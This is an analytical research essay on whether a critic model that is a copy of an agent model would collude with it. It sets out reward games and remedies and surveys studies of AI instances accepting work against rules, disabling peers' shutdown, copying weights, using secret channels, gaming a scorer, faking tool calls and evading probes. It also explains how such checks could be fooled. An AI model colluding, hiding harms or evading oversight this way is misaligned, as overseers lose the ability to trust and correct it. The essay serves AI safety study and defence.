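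He is more worried that AIs will have similar values by default. In his example, a future model, GPT-6, could hide a flaw in code that would later let GPT-8 escape human control. If GPT-6 expects GPT-8 to share its values, it has a reason to do this even if GPT-8 offers nothing in return. Carlsmith thinks that two models made in similar ways will probably have values much closer to each other's than to a given person's. This argument is stronger for two instances with identical weights.

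However, he also notes that different training might make AIs' motivations diverge more than human values do. A critic trained for a long time to find flaws may come to care about finding them, and its goals may then no longer match the agent's.

To collude, the critic also has to know that the action serves the goal. If it hasn't seen what the logs contain, it has no special reason to protect their deletion, and might warn about the audit for the reward. Hiding a harm on purpose requires much the same knowledge as exposing it, so giving the critic more documents to help it find harms also gives it more opportunities to recognise the ones it would rather not report.

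### Whether the critic expects a copy

A critic that wants the evidence destroyed may stay silent no matter which agent proposed deleting it. The agent's identity matters more when the critic gives up reward by staying silent in the hope that others will do the same for it, because the critic then needs some reason to think the agent would have stayed silent in its place.

Even if the designers don't say who wrote the proposal, the critic might guess that a copy of itself did, either from the style or because it knows that companies often use one model in both roles. In self-play debate, that guess would always be correct. But a critic can rarely be certain, because the proposal may come from another model, or the designers may have written it to test whether the critic speaks up. A cautious critic would report the harm if the penalty for being wrong about the author were large enough.

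### Coordination without messages

Suppose two copies in separate rooms each have to choose between two buttons. Each might reason that the other is thinking the same way and will probably press the same button. A copy that treats its own choice as evidence about the other's is following what philosophers call evidential decision theory, and it will pick the button that is best if both press it. A copy following causal decision theory considers only what its choice brings about. Since pressing a button has no effect on what happens in the other room, it takes the other's choice as given and does what is best for itself.

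It isn't obvious which way a trained model would reason, or whether it would reason consistently. The agent and the critic also face different choices. The agent has been working on the cloud bill for hours and has to decide what to propose, while the critic has just been told to look for flaws. They may reason alike only on a general question, such as whether instances of the model should protect each other. Because outputs are partly random, even two instances with the same instructions may answer that question differently.

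But the copies may not need to coordinate much. The critic sees the proposal before it decides, so only the agent has to predict what the other copy will do. It can do this by considering what it would do as the critic.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects even AIs with different goals to coordinate. In *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), he imagines an AI that designs microscopic machines and secretly wants to fill the universe with staples. A second AI checks the designs and secretly wants paperclips. The designer could commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its designs, without knowing what the checker wants. He concludes that any group of sufficiently intelligent agents can probably act as one, even if people set them against each other.

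The checker must be able to verify the commitment, and Yudkowsky says this requirement rules out human-level intelligences. Carlsmith adds that if the AIs are neural networks like today's, the designer would have to change its own weights to bind itself. The checker would have to find the commitment in those weights, which would take much better methods for interpreting networks than people have. The AIs would probably also have to keep these methods secret from people. Carlsmith considers these strong assumptions for systems that are only somewhat better than humans.

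AIs that never meet would face a further problem. If GPT-6 and GPT-8 have different goals, GPT-6 might hide the flaw because it predicts that GPT-8 will share power in return. But once GPT-8 can use the flaw, it could keep all the power. Carlsmith compares this to the puzzle of Parfit's Hitchhiker, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveller only if he predicts that the traveller will pay him once they reach town. The traveller would do best to be someone who pays, although paying gains him nothing once he has arrived.

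Two copies that both want the evidence destroyed don't need to bargain, because deleting it gives both of them what they want. They have nothing to divide and no promises to verify. Doubts about elaborate bargains between AIs are therefore only a weak objection to the claim that copies with a shared goal will collude.

### Two games

The numbers in this example are made up for illustration. Suppose one model serves as the agent in half of its sessions and as the critic in the other half, and the agent has proposed a harmful action. If the action passes, the agent gets a reward of 3 and the critic gets 0. If the critic reports the harm, the agent gets 0 and the critic gets 1.

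| Critic's choice | Agent's reward | Critic's reward | Average over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Reporting | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

A critic that maximizes reward only in its own session will report the harm, since a reward of 1 is higher than 0. But a model that picks one policy for all its sessions to maximize average reward will stay silent, even if it has no goal beyond reward.

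Training doesn't automatically favour the higher average reward. If the algorithm scores each critique by the critic's own reward, reporting always scores higher, so the critic learns to report. It would learn to stay silent if the developers credited each copy with the pair's total reward, which is 3 for silence and 1 for reporting. The developers can therefore avoid the simplest cause of collusion by keeping the two rewards separate. A model could still collude if it reasons about its average reward across roles and acts on that reasoning.

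A zero-sum rule removes the incentive to collude for such a model too. Suppose the agent earns 1 and the critic loses 1 if the action passes, while the agent loses 1 and the critic earns 1 if the critic reports it. Silence and reporting both average 0 over the two roles, so the copies can't raise their average reward by agreeing to stay silent.

This changes if the model also wants the harmful action to go ahead for its own sake. Let g be the value each copy places on this outcome, in the same units as reward.

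| Critic's choice | Value to the agent | Value to the critic | Average over both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 1 + g | −1 + g | g |
| Reporting | −1 | 1 | 0 |

Copies that treat their choices as linked compare the averages, so they prefer silence for any g above 0. A critic that treats its choice as independent compares −1 + g with 1, so it prefers silence only if g is above 2.

A critic could also fall somewhere in between. Take one session in which the model is the critic and another in which it is the agent. Suppose the critic believes that staying silent now makes it more likely, by a probability c, that a copy will stay silent when it is the agent. Silence costs it 2 − g in the first session and gains it c(2 + g) on average in the second. It therefore prefers silence when

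g > 2(1 − c)/(1 + c).

| Strength of the link, c | Value of g above which the critic stays silent |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0 |

A weaker link is enough for collusion if the model considers many sessions at once, because gains and losses of reward largely cancel out between its sessions as agent and as critic, while g counts every time. With fifty sessions in each role and a link of 0.5 between them, the threshold falls from 0.67 to about 0.02. This assumes that the model cares equally about rewards in all its sessions, which would not be true of an instance that wants only its own reward.

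Larger rewards and penalties discourage collusion if the critic chooses independently. With rewards of plus or minus 10, such a critic stays silent only when g is above 20. But larger rewards have no effect on copies whose choices are fully linked, because the gains and losses still average out to 0. A zero-sum rule can therefore stop copies that want reward from colluding, but it can't be relied on to stop copies that share a goal in the world and make linked choices.

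If g is above 2, the shared goal is strong enough that the critic would stay silent even without any link, so it doesn't matter how the copies coordinate.

### Whether critic training removes the disposition

The games treat g as fixed, but training as a critic might reduce it. In a footnote, Karnofsky considers an AI with a hidden aim that might keep a security hole secret until it had found enough others to exploit them together. He sees a reason for optimism because a system rewarded only for finding and patching holes gains more from revealing one than from almost anything else it could do. If several such systems must each find something the others missed, one that holds back will score poorly, and it can't be confident that the others will keep the secret.

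However, a critic could earn nearly all of this reward and still protect the few actions that matter to it. Suppose it reviews 10,000 actions in training, can earn 1 for a valid criticism of each, and stays silent about five that serve its goal. It loses 0.05% of its reward, or less if it points out other flaws in those five actions.

A model could also protect its disposition by withholding effort during training so that it never names a certain kind of harm, since training can't reward a report that the critic never makes. In debate, both sides could do this, and the debates would still look like real contests because they would still argue about everything else.

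To collude successfully, the model would have to hide the harm very consistently. If it reported the harm 1% of the time, a thousand opportunities would produce about ten reports, and each would earn a reward that makes further reports more likely. Developers could also first train the critic to imitate human-written critiques that name this kind of harm, but only for harms they have thought of.

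A scheming critic might instead report every harm during training, then stay silent once its weights are fixed. It would have to tell training from real use and keep its goal through a long period of acting against it. Carlsmith doubts that a goal would reliably survive this. While the model is only pretending to cooperate, its behaviour doesn't depend on exactly what its goal is, so the goal could drift.

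Karnofsky's longer essay *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) proposes a way to test whether a model is holding back. A company puts an AI in a virtual environment that the AI is able to take over. The company commits to spending $10 million on running the environment and then shutting down both the environment and the AI, whatever the AI does. An AI that wants control therefore has a reason to take it now. If it behaves well to avoid warning humans, it is betting that some distant future AI will repay it.

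That gamble is less of a deterrent if the AI's goal concerns the world rather than itself. Such an AI doesn't need repayment, as long as it expects later systems to share its goal. The test would therefore be more informative about models that want control for themselves than about the models most likely to collude with their copies.

### Two copies or many different critics

Eric Drexler disagrees with the view that highly capable AIs will inevitably collude. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (Drexler, 2025), which reprints part of a 2019 report of his, he lists conditions that make collusion easier or harder. The two-copy proposal has some of each:

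| Makes collusion easier | Makes collusion harder | In the two-copy proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Few participants | Many participants | Two |
| Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless everyone joins | One report can be enough to stop the action |
| Similar histories and goals | Different histories and opposed goals | The same weights, but opposed rewards under a zero-sum rule |
| Free communication | Limited channels | The critic sees only what the designers pass on |
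| Repeated decisions that others can observe | Single decisions that are hard to observe | Repeated during training, separate once the weights are fixed |
| Shared knowledge of all these conditions | No such shared knowledge | It depends on what the critic can infer |

Drexler's design would use many different systems. Some would propose plans, others would compete to criticise them, and people would choose among the plans. Any one of the critics could expose a deception. He argues that developers already have practical reasons to build systems this way, since varied proposals and critics also produce better answers.

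Adding more copies would not have the same effect, because if ten critics with the same weights all follow the same reasoning, they will all stay silent. It is safer to count them as one source of information than as ten participants. Drexler's argument therefore supports adding a different kind of critic more than it supports the two-copy proposal.

Yudkowsky would not expect the variety to help for long. He thinks twenty superintelligences with different goals would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about the code of such systems and so can't join the bargain. He and Drexler disagree partly about what the systems would be like. Yudkowsky assumes agents that each have a goal and look for ways to achieve it. Drexler thinks very capable AI doesn't have to be a single entity with goals, and that a fixed model answering separate questions has little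 opportunity to build an alliance. An AI agent that works for days and remembers its earlier sessions is closer to the kind of system Yudkowsky assumes.

Carlsmith takes the possibility of coordination seriously, but he thinks Yudkowsky assumes too quickly that it will be feasible and that joining forces against people will be the obvious choice for every AI that matters. He suggests that much of this view comes from imagining AIs vastly more powerful than people. If AIs were only somewhat superhuman, people would still hold most of the power, and the AIs might do better by cooperating with people.

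Karnofsky sees similarity as both a strength and a weakness when one AI checks another. In the longer essay, he argues that an auditor that thinks like the system it supervises can see the same opportunities for deception without being cleverer than people, because it has the same unusual abilities. But he warns that an auditor with hidden aims of its own may serve them best by not mentioning the most important problems it finds. He suggests using systems that are different enough to make coordination difficult, including some with deliberately limited abilities.

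He also worries that checks between AIs may work well for some time and then fail without visible signs once the systems become capable enough to coordinate very well. A critic's good record with weaker models would then be poor evidence about its stronger successors.

### Remedies and objections to them

Developers could train the agent and the critic separately after making the copy. The agent's reward would then never update the critic's weights, so training could not teach the critic to accept less reward in one role for more in the other. The critic's goals might also diverge from the agent's. But if the model acquired its goal before the split, both copies start with it, and a short period of training on critiques may not change it. Carlsmith expects different versions of the same model to have much in common. Longer training might change the goal, but it would also make the critic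 less similar to the agent, and so less likely to notice what the agent noticed.

They could also keep the two instances from sharing memory. If each review starts in a new session without notes from earlier ones, the critic can't return a favour or punish an agent that once reported it. This prevents bargains that depend on a history, but not silence that comes from a shared goal or similar reasoning, since neither requires a message. The agent may also be able to hide a signal in the proposal, such as an odd phrase that a copy would understand and a person would overlook. Having a different model reword the proposal would remove some of these signals.

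Hiding the author's identity weakens the link between the copies' choices. Suppose a critic can't tell who wrote a proposal, only a quarter of the proposals it sees come from copies, and different models review the agent's work equally often. Then even a perfect link between copies gives a c of only 0.25, and the threshold for silence in the two-session example rises from 0 to 1.2. However, models may still recognise their own style. Hiding the author also has no effect on a critic whose goal is for the action to pass, whoever proposed it.

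The fourth remedy is to mix in proposals with planted flaws, so that the designers know the right answer and can penalise silence. Suppose one in ten of the proposals that would tempt the copies to collude is a plant. As in the zero-sum game, the critic gets 1 for reporting a planted flaw and −1 for staying silent. If fully linked copies stay silent about all ten, they gain a combined 2g from each of the nine real proposals and lose 2 on the plant, because the critic gets −1 instead of 1. Silence then benefits them only if 18g is greater than 2, so g must be above about 0.11. If the rewards for plants are ten times as large, g must exceed about 1.1, so larger rewards can deter even fully linked copies.

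This works only if the critic can't recognise the plants. If it can, it will report those and stay silent about the rest, and the threshold returns to 0. Plants written by people may look artificial, and plants written by a copy may be easy for the critic to identify. Both also cover only the kinds of harm that designers have imagined. The best plants may be harmful proposals that real agents made and someone later discovered, with the original files still attached.

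Developers could find such cases by examining a few approved actions far more thoroughly than usual. Karnofsky suggests spending a hundred times the normal effort on code that has already passed review, or going back to actions from early in training with better AI assistance than was available then. A critic that stayed silent about the logs could then be caught long after the deletion. If such an audit found a concealed harm, he would treat it as evidence that the company's methods were failing. He would want the company to look for better methods and warn other developers, not just penalise the model and carry on.

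## Evidence on cooperation between model instances

In several experiments and one real intrusion, model instances have cooperated against a rule or against the people in charge of them. How strongly this supports the argument that copies will collude depends on whether the instances had the same weights, whether any of them could have gained by reporting the others, and whether their behavior can be explained without a shared goal.

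### Two instances that check each other's work

In *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) had two instances of the same model check each other's work over ten episodes. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, reuse this game, in which each episode has five steps:

1. Each instance uses tools to solve its own task, such as analysing code or extracting records. The game keeps a complete log of its tool calls.
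2. The two exchange five rounds of messages, each of at most 200 characters.
3. Each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rule allows it to accept only if it has received the other's complete, unaltered log.
4. Both instances receive 10 points for each verdict that correctly reflects whether the work was right. The game also tells them which verdicts were wrong.
5. Each writes a private note about why it earned that reward, and remembers this and everything else in later episodes.

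The messages can carry about 1,000 characters in total, but a typical log has 3,000 to 17,000, so the complete log never arrives and the rule always requires rejection. An episode counts as collusive if both instances accept anyway.

According to Luo and colleagues, the original study found that instances came to accept work without the log in 93.6% of interactions across ten models, but never in the first episode. Luo and colleagues reanalysed ten task sequences, in which the share of collusive episodes ranged from 14.0% for Gemma 4 31B to 85.0% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Claude Opus 4.6 solved its own tasks most often and colluded in 82.0% of episodes.

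The two instances shared weights. An instance could earn points by rejecting faulty work, but it got nothing for reporting that the other had broken the rule. Both also received the same total, so neither could gain at the other's expense.

### Why the feedback favours acceptance

Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, which solved about 87% of its tasks. An instance that accepts blindly therefore earns 8.7 points on average for its verdict, while one that follows the rule and rejects earns 1.3. These averages would be the same if each instance received only the points for its own verdict.

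The weights stay fixed during the game, but an instance can learn from what it remembers. After it gets feedback a few times that its rejection was wrong, it tends to write a note that relaxes the rule, for example that it shouldn't automatically reject work when the log is missing. In the original study's records, 98 of 100 Qwen3.6 instances and all 100 Claude Opus 4.6 instances wrote such a note before they first accepted work without the log.

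Designers could add a penalty for accepting faulty work. Let p be the chance that the other's work is correct and λ the extra penalty. If the work is correct, accepting it earns 1 and rejecting it earns −1. If it is faulty, accepting it earns −(1 + λ) and rejecting it earns 1. On average, accepting earns

p − (1 − p)(1 + λ),

and rejecting earns

−p + (1 − p) = 1 − 2p.

Accepting without the log therefore pays better when

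p − (1 − p)(1 + λ) > 1 − 2p,

which simplifies to

λ < (4p − 2)/(1 − p).

At p = 0.87, the right-hand side is 1.48/0.13, so following the rule is the better choice only if the extra penalty exceeds about 11. The more reliable the model is, the larger the penalty has to be.

| Chance that the work is correct | Extra penalty needed |
|---|---|
| 75% | 4 |
| 87% | 11.4 |
| 95% | 36 |
| 99% | 196 |

The same problem could arise in the two-copy proposal if the overseer judged critiques by how the action turned out. Suppose most deletions of old logs cause no trouble. A critic that objects whenever nobody has checked who needs the logs would usually seem wrong, so it would learn to approve them.

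### Rewarding a verdict for its evidence

Luo and colleagues changed what training rewards. A verdict earns points for being correct only if the complete log has arrived:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log arrived, work correct | 1 | −1 |
| Log arrived, work faulty | −1 | 1 |
| Log did not arrive | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, rejecting now earns more than accepting, however reliable the other instance is. But rejecting everything isn't the best strategy, because a correct verdict based on the log earns 1.

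Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. The instances still received the old feedback during the game, and only the weight updates used the new reward. They also rewarded the model for solving its own tasks, because without this reward it became worse at them.

On ten new task sequences, collusion fell from 65.0% of episodes to 1.0% after training. The model solved 86.5% of its own tasks, down from 87.0%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In games where the log could be sent, it accepted the work in 92.3% of cases once the log had arrived, almost exactly as often as before, so it had not simply learned to reject. After a rejection that was marked wrong in the game, the trained model still wrote a note relaxing the rule 32% of the time, but it rarely acted on these notes.

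Luo and colleagues also paired a trained instance with an untrained one. The trained instance accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% for untrained instances paired with each other. The untrained partner hardly changed its behaviour. A critic that starts as a copy of the agent can therefore learn to resist it, at least when the rule is this clear.

A short program can check whether the log arrived, but not whether a critic has mentioned every consequence that matters. In the log example, developers could reward the critic for withholding approval until it has the agent's full session record. The critic would then see the auditors' notice. But to reward its verdict, developers would still have to know whether the deletion was harmful, and the critic could correctly reject the deletion without mentioning the audit.

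### Collusion without a hidden goal

The instances collude in this game, in the sense used here, because their behavior benefits both of them and defeats the check. But a desire for points is enough to explain that behavior. Neither instance has to care about what happens outside the game or expect its partner to be a copy. Each can learn separately that accepting earns points, so the explanation doesn't depend on the premises of the argument about copies.

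*Sticky Collusion* (Cahyono, 2026) shows that the shared weights matter little here. Cahyono ran the game with three other models, using only code tasks and two rounds of messages. Once a pair had colluded twice, he saved its history and resumed from it several times, changing one thing each time. The table gives the share of later episodes in which both instances accepted.

| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite |
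|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| The reward stops, and a notice says so | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Each acceptance costs 10 points, and an audit message explains why | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| The reward stops, and one instance loses its memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| The reward stops, and both lose their memory | 0% | 0% | 0% |

When one instance lost its memory and the reward stopped, its partner kept accepting in 73%, 99% and 56% of its verdicts for the three models. The instance without a memory never accepted, so having the same weights as its partner wasn't enough to make it cooperate.

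If the reward continued, the fresh instance often learned to accept as well. The same happened when Cahyono used a different model instead. Collusion returned within five episodes in 69 of 90 such runs, so it didn't require shared weights either.

Collusion began with an explicit agreement in 5 of the 15 Gemini histories and 4 of the 15 DeepSeek histories, but in none of the GPT-6-Luna histories. In one case, a Gemini instance pointed out that complete logs wouldn't fit and suggested that both accept if the conclusions seemed reasonable. This is open coordination, but the reward and an impossible rule can again explain it.

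The impossible rule is also the most artificial part of the game. An instance that obeys it has to reject work that is usually correct, and then receives feedback that it was wrong. To test the instances without this conflict, Cahyono let the complete logs through and made one instance's work faulty. Instances that had been colluding accepted the faulty work in only 2 of 135 cases, so they had learned to do without a log they couldn't get rather than to approve whatever their partner did.

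His figures may overstate how persistent collusion is, because he studied only pairs that had started colluding within ten episodes. Still, real reviewers also face rules that are hard to follow, such as reading an entire session record before a deadline. A critic that starts each review in a fresh context can't learn from earlier reviews which shortcuts worked. But if developers reward such shortcuts during training, the critic can learn them in its weights, and a fresh context won't remove them.

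### Models that protect other models

A hidden preference seems a more plausible explanation for the results of some experiments in which one model could prevent another's shutdown. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (Potter et al., 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. According to *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026), the setting was a fictional company where the tested model had to grade another model's work or manage the files containing that model's weights. Doing this properly would lead to the other model's shutdown, and nobody asked the tested model to prevent that.

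All eight models showed some protective behaviour. They raised failing scores, turned off the shutdown mechanism or copied the other model's weights to another server. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the task, calling it unethical. The models also protected peers they recognised as uncooperative, though less often.

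This is closer to the feared kind of collusion, because a critic gives a false report to bring about an outcome that nobody told it to pursue. But in these tests, the model being protected need not be a copy of the critic. The critic was also instructed to grade accurately, but it was not rewarded for exposing the other model's failures.

The critic alone wanting the other model to survive would be enough to explain the results, so the two models needn't share a goal either. The researchers don't know whether the critic wants this. According to Kahn, they also consider that the models may be playing a role, repeating patterns from their training data, or applying what they learned about avoiding harm too broadly. In another article, Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of a general aversion to harming other agents, or "something resembling AI solidarity".

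A later replication on LessWrong, *Peer-Preservation in LLMs*, casts doubt on solidarity as the explanation. Some of its trials replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired for a low score, and kept everything else the same. The four models in this test protected humans and AI systems to a similar extent, with no significant difference. An evaluator that tends to spare anyone from serious consequences could produce both results without loyalty to AI systems.

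The replication supports the main finding but not the exact rates. The protective behaviour appeared again across five models and was generally stronger towards peers with a good record of cooperation. The rates for GPT-5.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were within 10 percentage points of the originals, but some for Gemini 3 Flash differed by more than 20. When the original researchers reran Gemini 3 Flash, their results also differed from the published ones.

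The replication suggests that an overseer might be able to detect such behaviour by reading the critic's reasoning. In the transcripts where Kimi K2.5 misbehaved, a language model classified 99% of its reasoning as showing that it recognised the conflict with its instructions and justified the action anyway. Further training changed the form of the behaviour more than its overall frequency. Over the later stages of training, OLMo-3-7B, a small open model, became less likely to copy weights and more likely to behave well only under supervision.

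For the two-copy proposal, it matters whether the critic thinks its report will harm the agent. A critic might judge a plan to delete logs differently if it has read that a bad review will lead to the agent's shutdown. Developers can reduce this pressure by leaving such consequences, and any record of how well the two have worked together, out of the critic's instructions.

### Secret channels and unfair advantages

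Models may also cooperate at a group's expense when they have a private way to communicate. In *COLOSSEUM*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of agents a joint task, such as assigning software tickets or arranging hospital transfers, and let two of the agents talk on a secret channel. The researchers measured collusion partly by how much the group's result worsened:

loss = score in normal operation − score with the coalition's choices.

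If the group would normally score 90 but scores 80 when the two agents coordinate their choices, the loss is 10. The two agents count as colluding if the loss reaches a set threshold. A language model also judged whether their messages showed collusion.

Most of the nineteen models showed some tendency to collude in this test, even though their instructions gave them no goal except the joint one. But some of the messages look harmless. In one example, an agent tells its partner which poster task it has chosen and suggests that they avoid doing the same work. Two agents that coordinate this way and neglect everyone else could harm the group's result without having a hidden goal.

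Nakamura and colleagues also found cases where agents used their messages to plan collusion but often didn't carry it out. Judging a critic only by what it writes could therefore overstate collusion, while judging it only by its final verdict could miss an attempt. The experiments varied the coalition's goal, its methods of persuasion and the communication network, but they don't show what difference shared weights make. None of the agents had the job of reporting the secret channel.

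Zeng and Rudzicz (2026), in *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, gave models an explicit choice about whether to collude in two games, one about bluffing at cards and the other about sharing a resource. They offered the models a secret channel or secret strategic hints, and described the tool as unfair to the other players. A model that accepted had to choose a partner, and the tool worked only if the partner also agreed.

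Ten of the twelve models accepted both tools at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused every offer that described the tools as unfair. When the description was neutral, Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted the channel every time and the hints 49% of the time, while Qwen accepted the channel 58% of the time and the hints 90% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 also refused offers described as unfair but accepted neutral ones.

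Some models accepted partly because their instructions told them to maximise survival and points. Without those instructions, GPT-4.1's acceptance of the hints fell from 100% to 14%, though it still always accepted the channel. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance fell to 24% for the hints and 68% for the channel. The eight open models accepted or refused as before.

The models' choice of partners does not suggest that cooperation depends on shared weights. When GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 accepted the hints, they chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 as their partner at least 95% of the time. Claude always refused, so few of these alliances formed. The models were competing in a game with an assigned goal and had no reward for reporting an offer, so these results are better evidence of their willingness to take an advantage than of loyalty between copies.

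Wording matters when testing critics, because a critic that refuses an offer of "secret collusion" might readily use a notes file shared with the agent if the instructions call the file a coordination tool. Developers should test the arrangement with the same wording they will use in deployment.

### Agents in the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI coordinated an intrusion into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but they turned a software package repository into a shared message board. Luo and colleagues summarise the reports that OpenAI and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, published in August. METR found that the agents were trying to get the evaluation's scoring program to mark impossible tasks as passed. OpenAI's list of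 causes included unauthorised communication and agents adopting goals from one another. The agents may therefore have come to share a goal during the incident, rather than starting with one in their weights. Luo and colleagues don't say whether the agents shared weights or could earn a reward for reporting one another. They mention no agent that objected or alerted anyone, but their summary is only a few sentences long, so this is weak evidence that none did.

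According to the same summary, METR also found that agents had faked tool calls in their own transcripts. A critic that relies on the agent's transcript may therefore be reading a false record.

### Looking for a shared goal inside the model

If the agent and the critic share a hidden goal, their messages may not reveal it. Researchers can instead look for it with a probe, a small classifier trained on a model's activations. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (Mohsin and Rahman, 2026) tested such probes on simulated committees of Qwen3-14B instances. The members had to choose between two options, and some had secret instructions to promote the one that the evidence didn't support.

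Existing probes that seemed to detect colluders almost perfectly had never been tested on an agent that received secret instructions to collude and refused. An established type of probe distinguished these refusers from colluders no better than chance. The best new probe separated them perfectly at first, with an AUROC of 1.00, but this fell to 0.61 once the researchers removed the secret instructions and private messages from the context, because the probe had mainly been detecting the instructions rather than the decision to collude.

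Mohsin and Rahman then put the goal into the weights by training a version of the model on the replies of agents that had colluded, with the secret instructions removed. Instances of this version voted for the worse option 96.1% of the time in a pilot, while instances of the original model never did. The best probe, trained only on agents with secret instructions, had an AUROC of 0.995 for distinguishing instances trained on colluders' replies from instances trained on honest ones. It worked almost as well on messages written before any colluder had publicly argued for the worse option.

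A probe can therefore detect a shared goal trained into the weights, at least in this narrow test. But at the alarm threshold the researchers set in advance, it also flagged 21% of the groups with honest training and 28% of those using the original model. A second probe, trained on agents' choices to join or refuse, raised no false alarms but detected only 14% of the groups with the trained goal. The trained goal was also similar to the one in the instructions the probes had learned from, and the best probe may have detected other traces of the training replies.

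Mohsin and Rahman also applied their probe to records from the peer-verification game without retraining it. It did no better than chance, while a simple classifier that used only the words in the messages had an AUROC of 0.89. The probe may have failed because the instances in that game had no hidden goal to detect, or because it didn't transfer to the new task.

In the two-copy proposal, neither the agent nor the critic could serve as the honest example for setting a probe's threshold if they shared the goal. An earlier version of the model might, if it didn't already have the goal.
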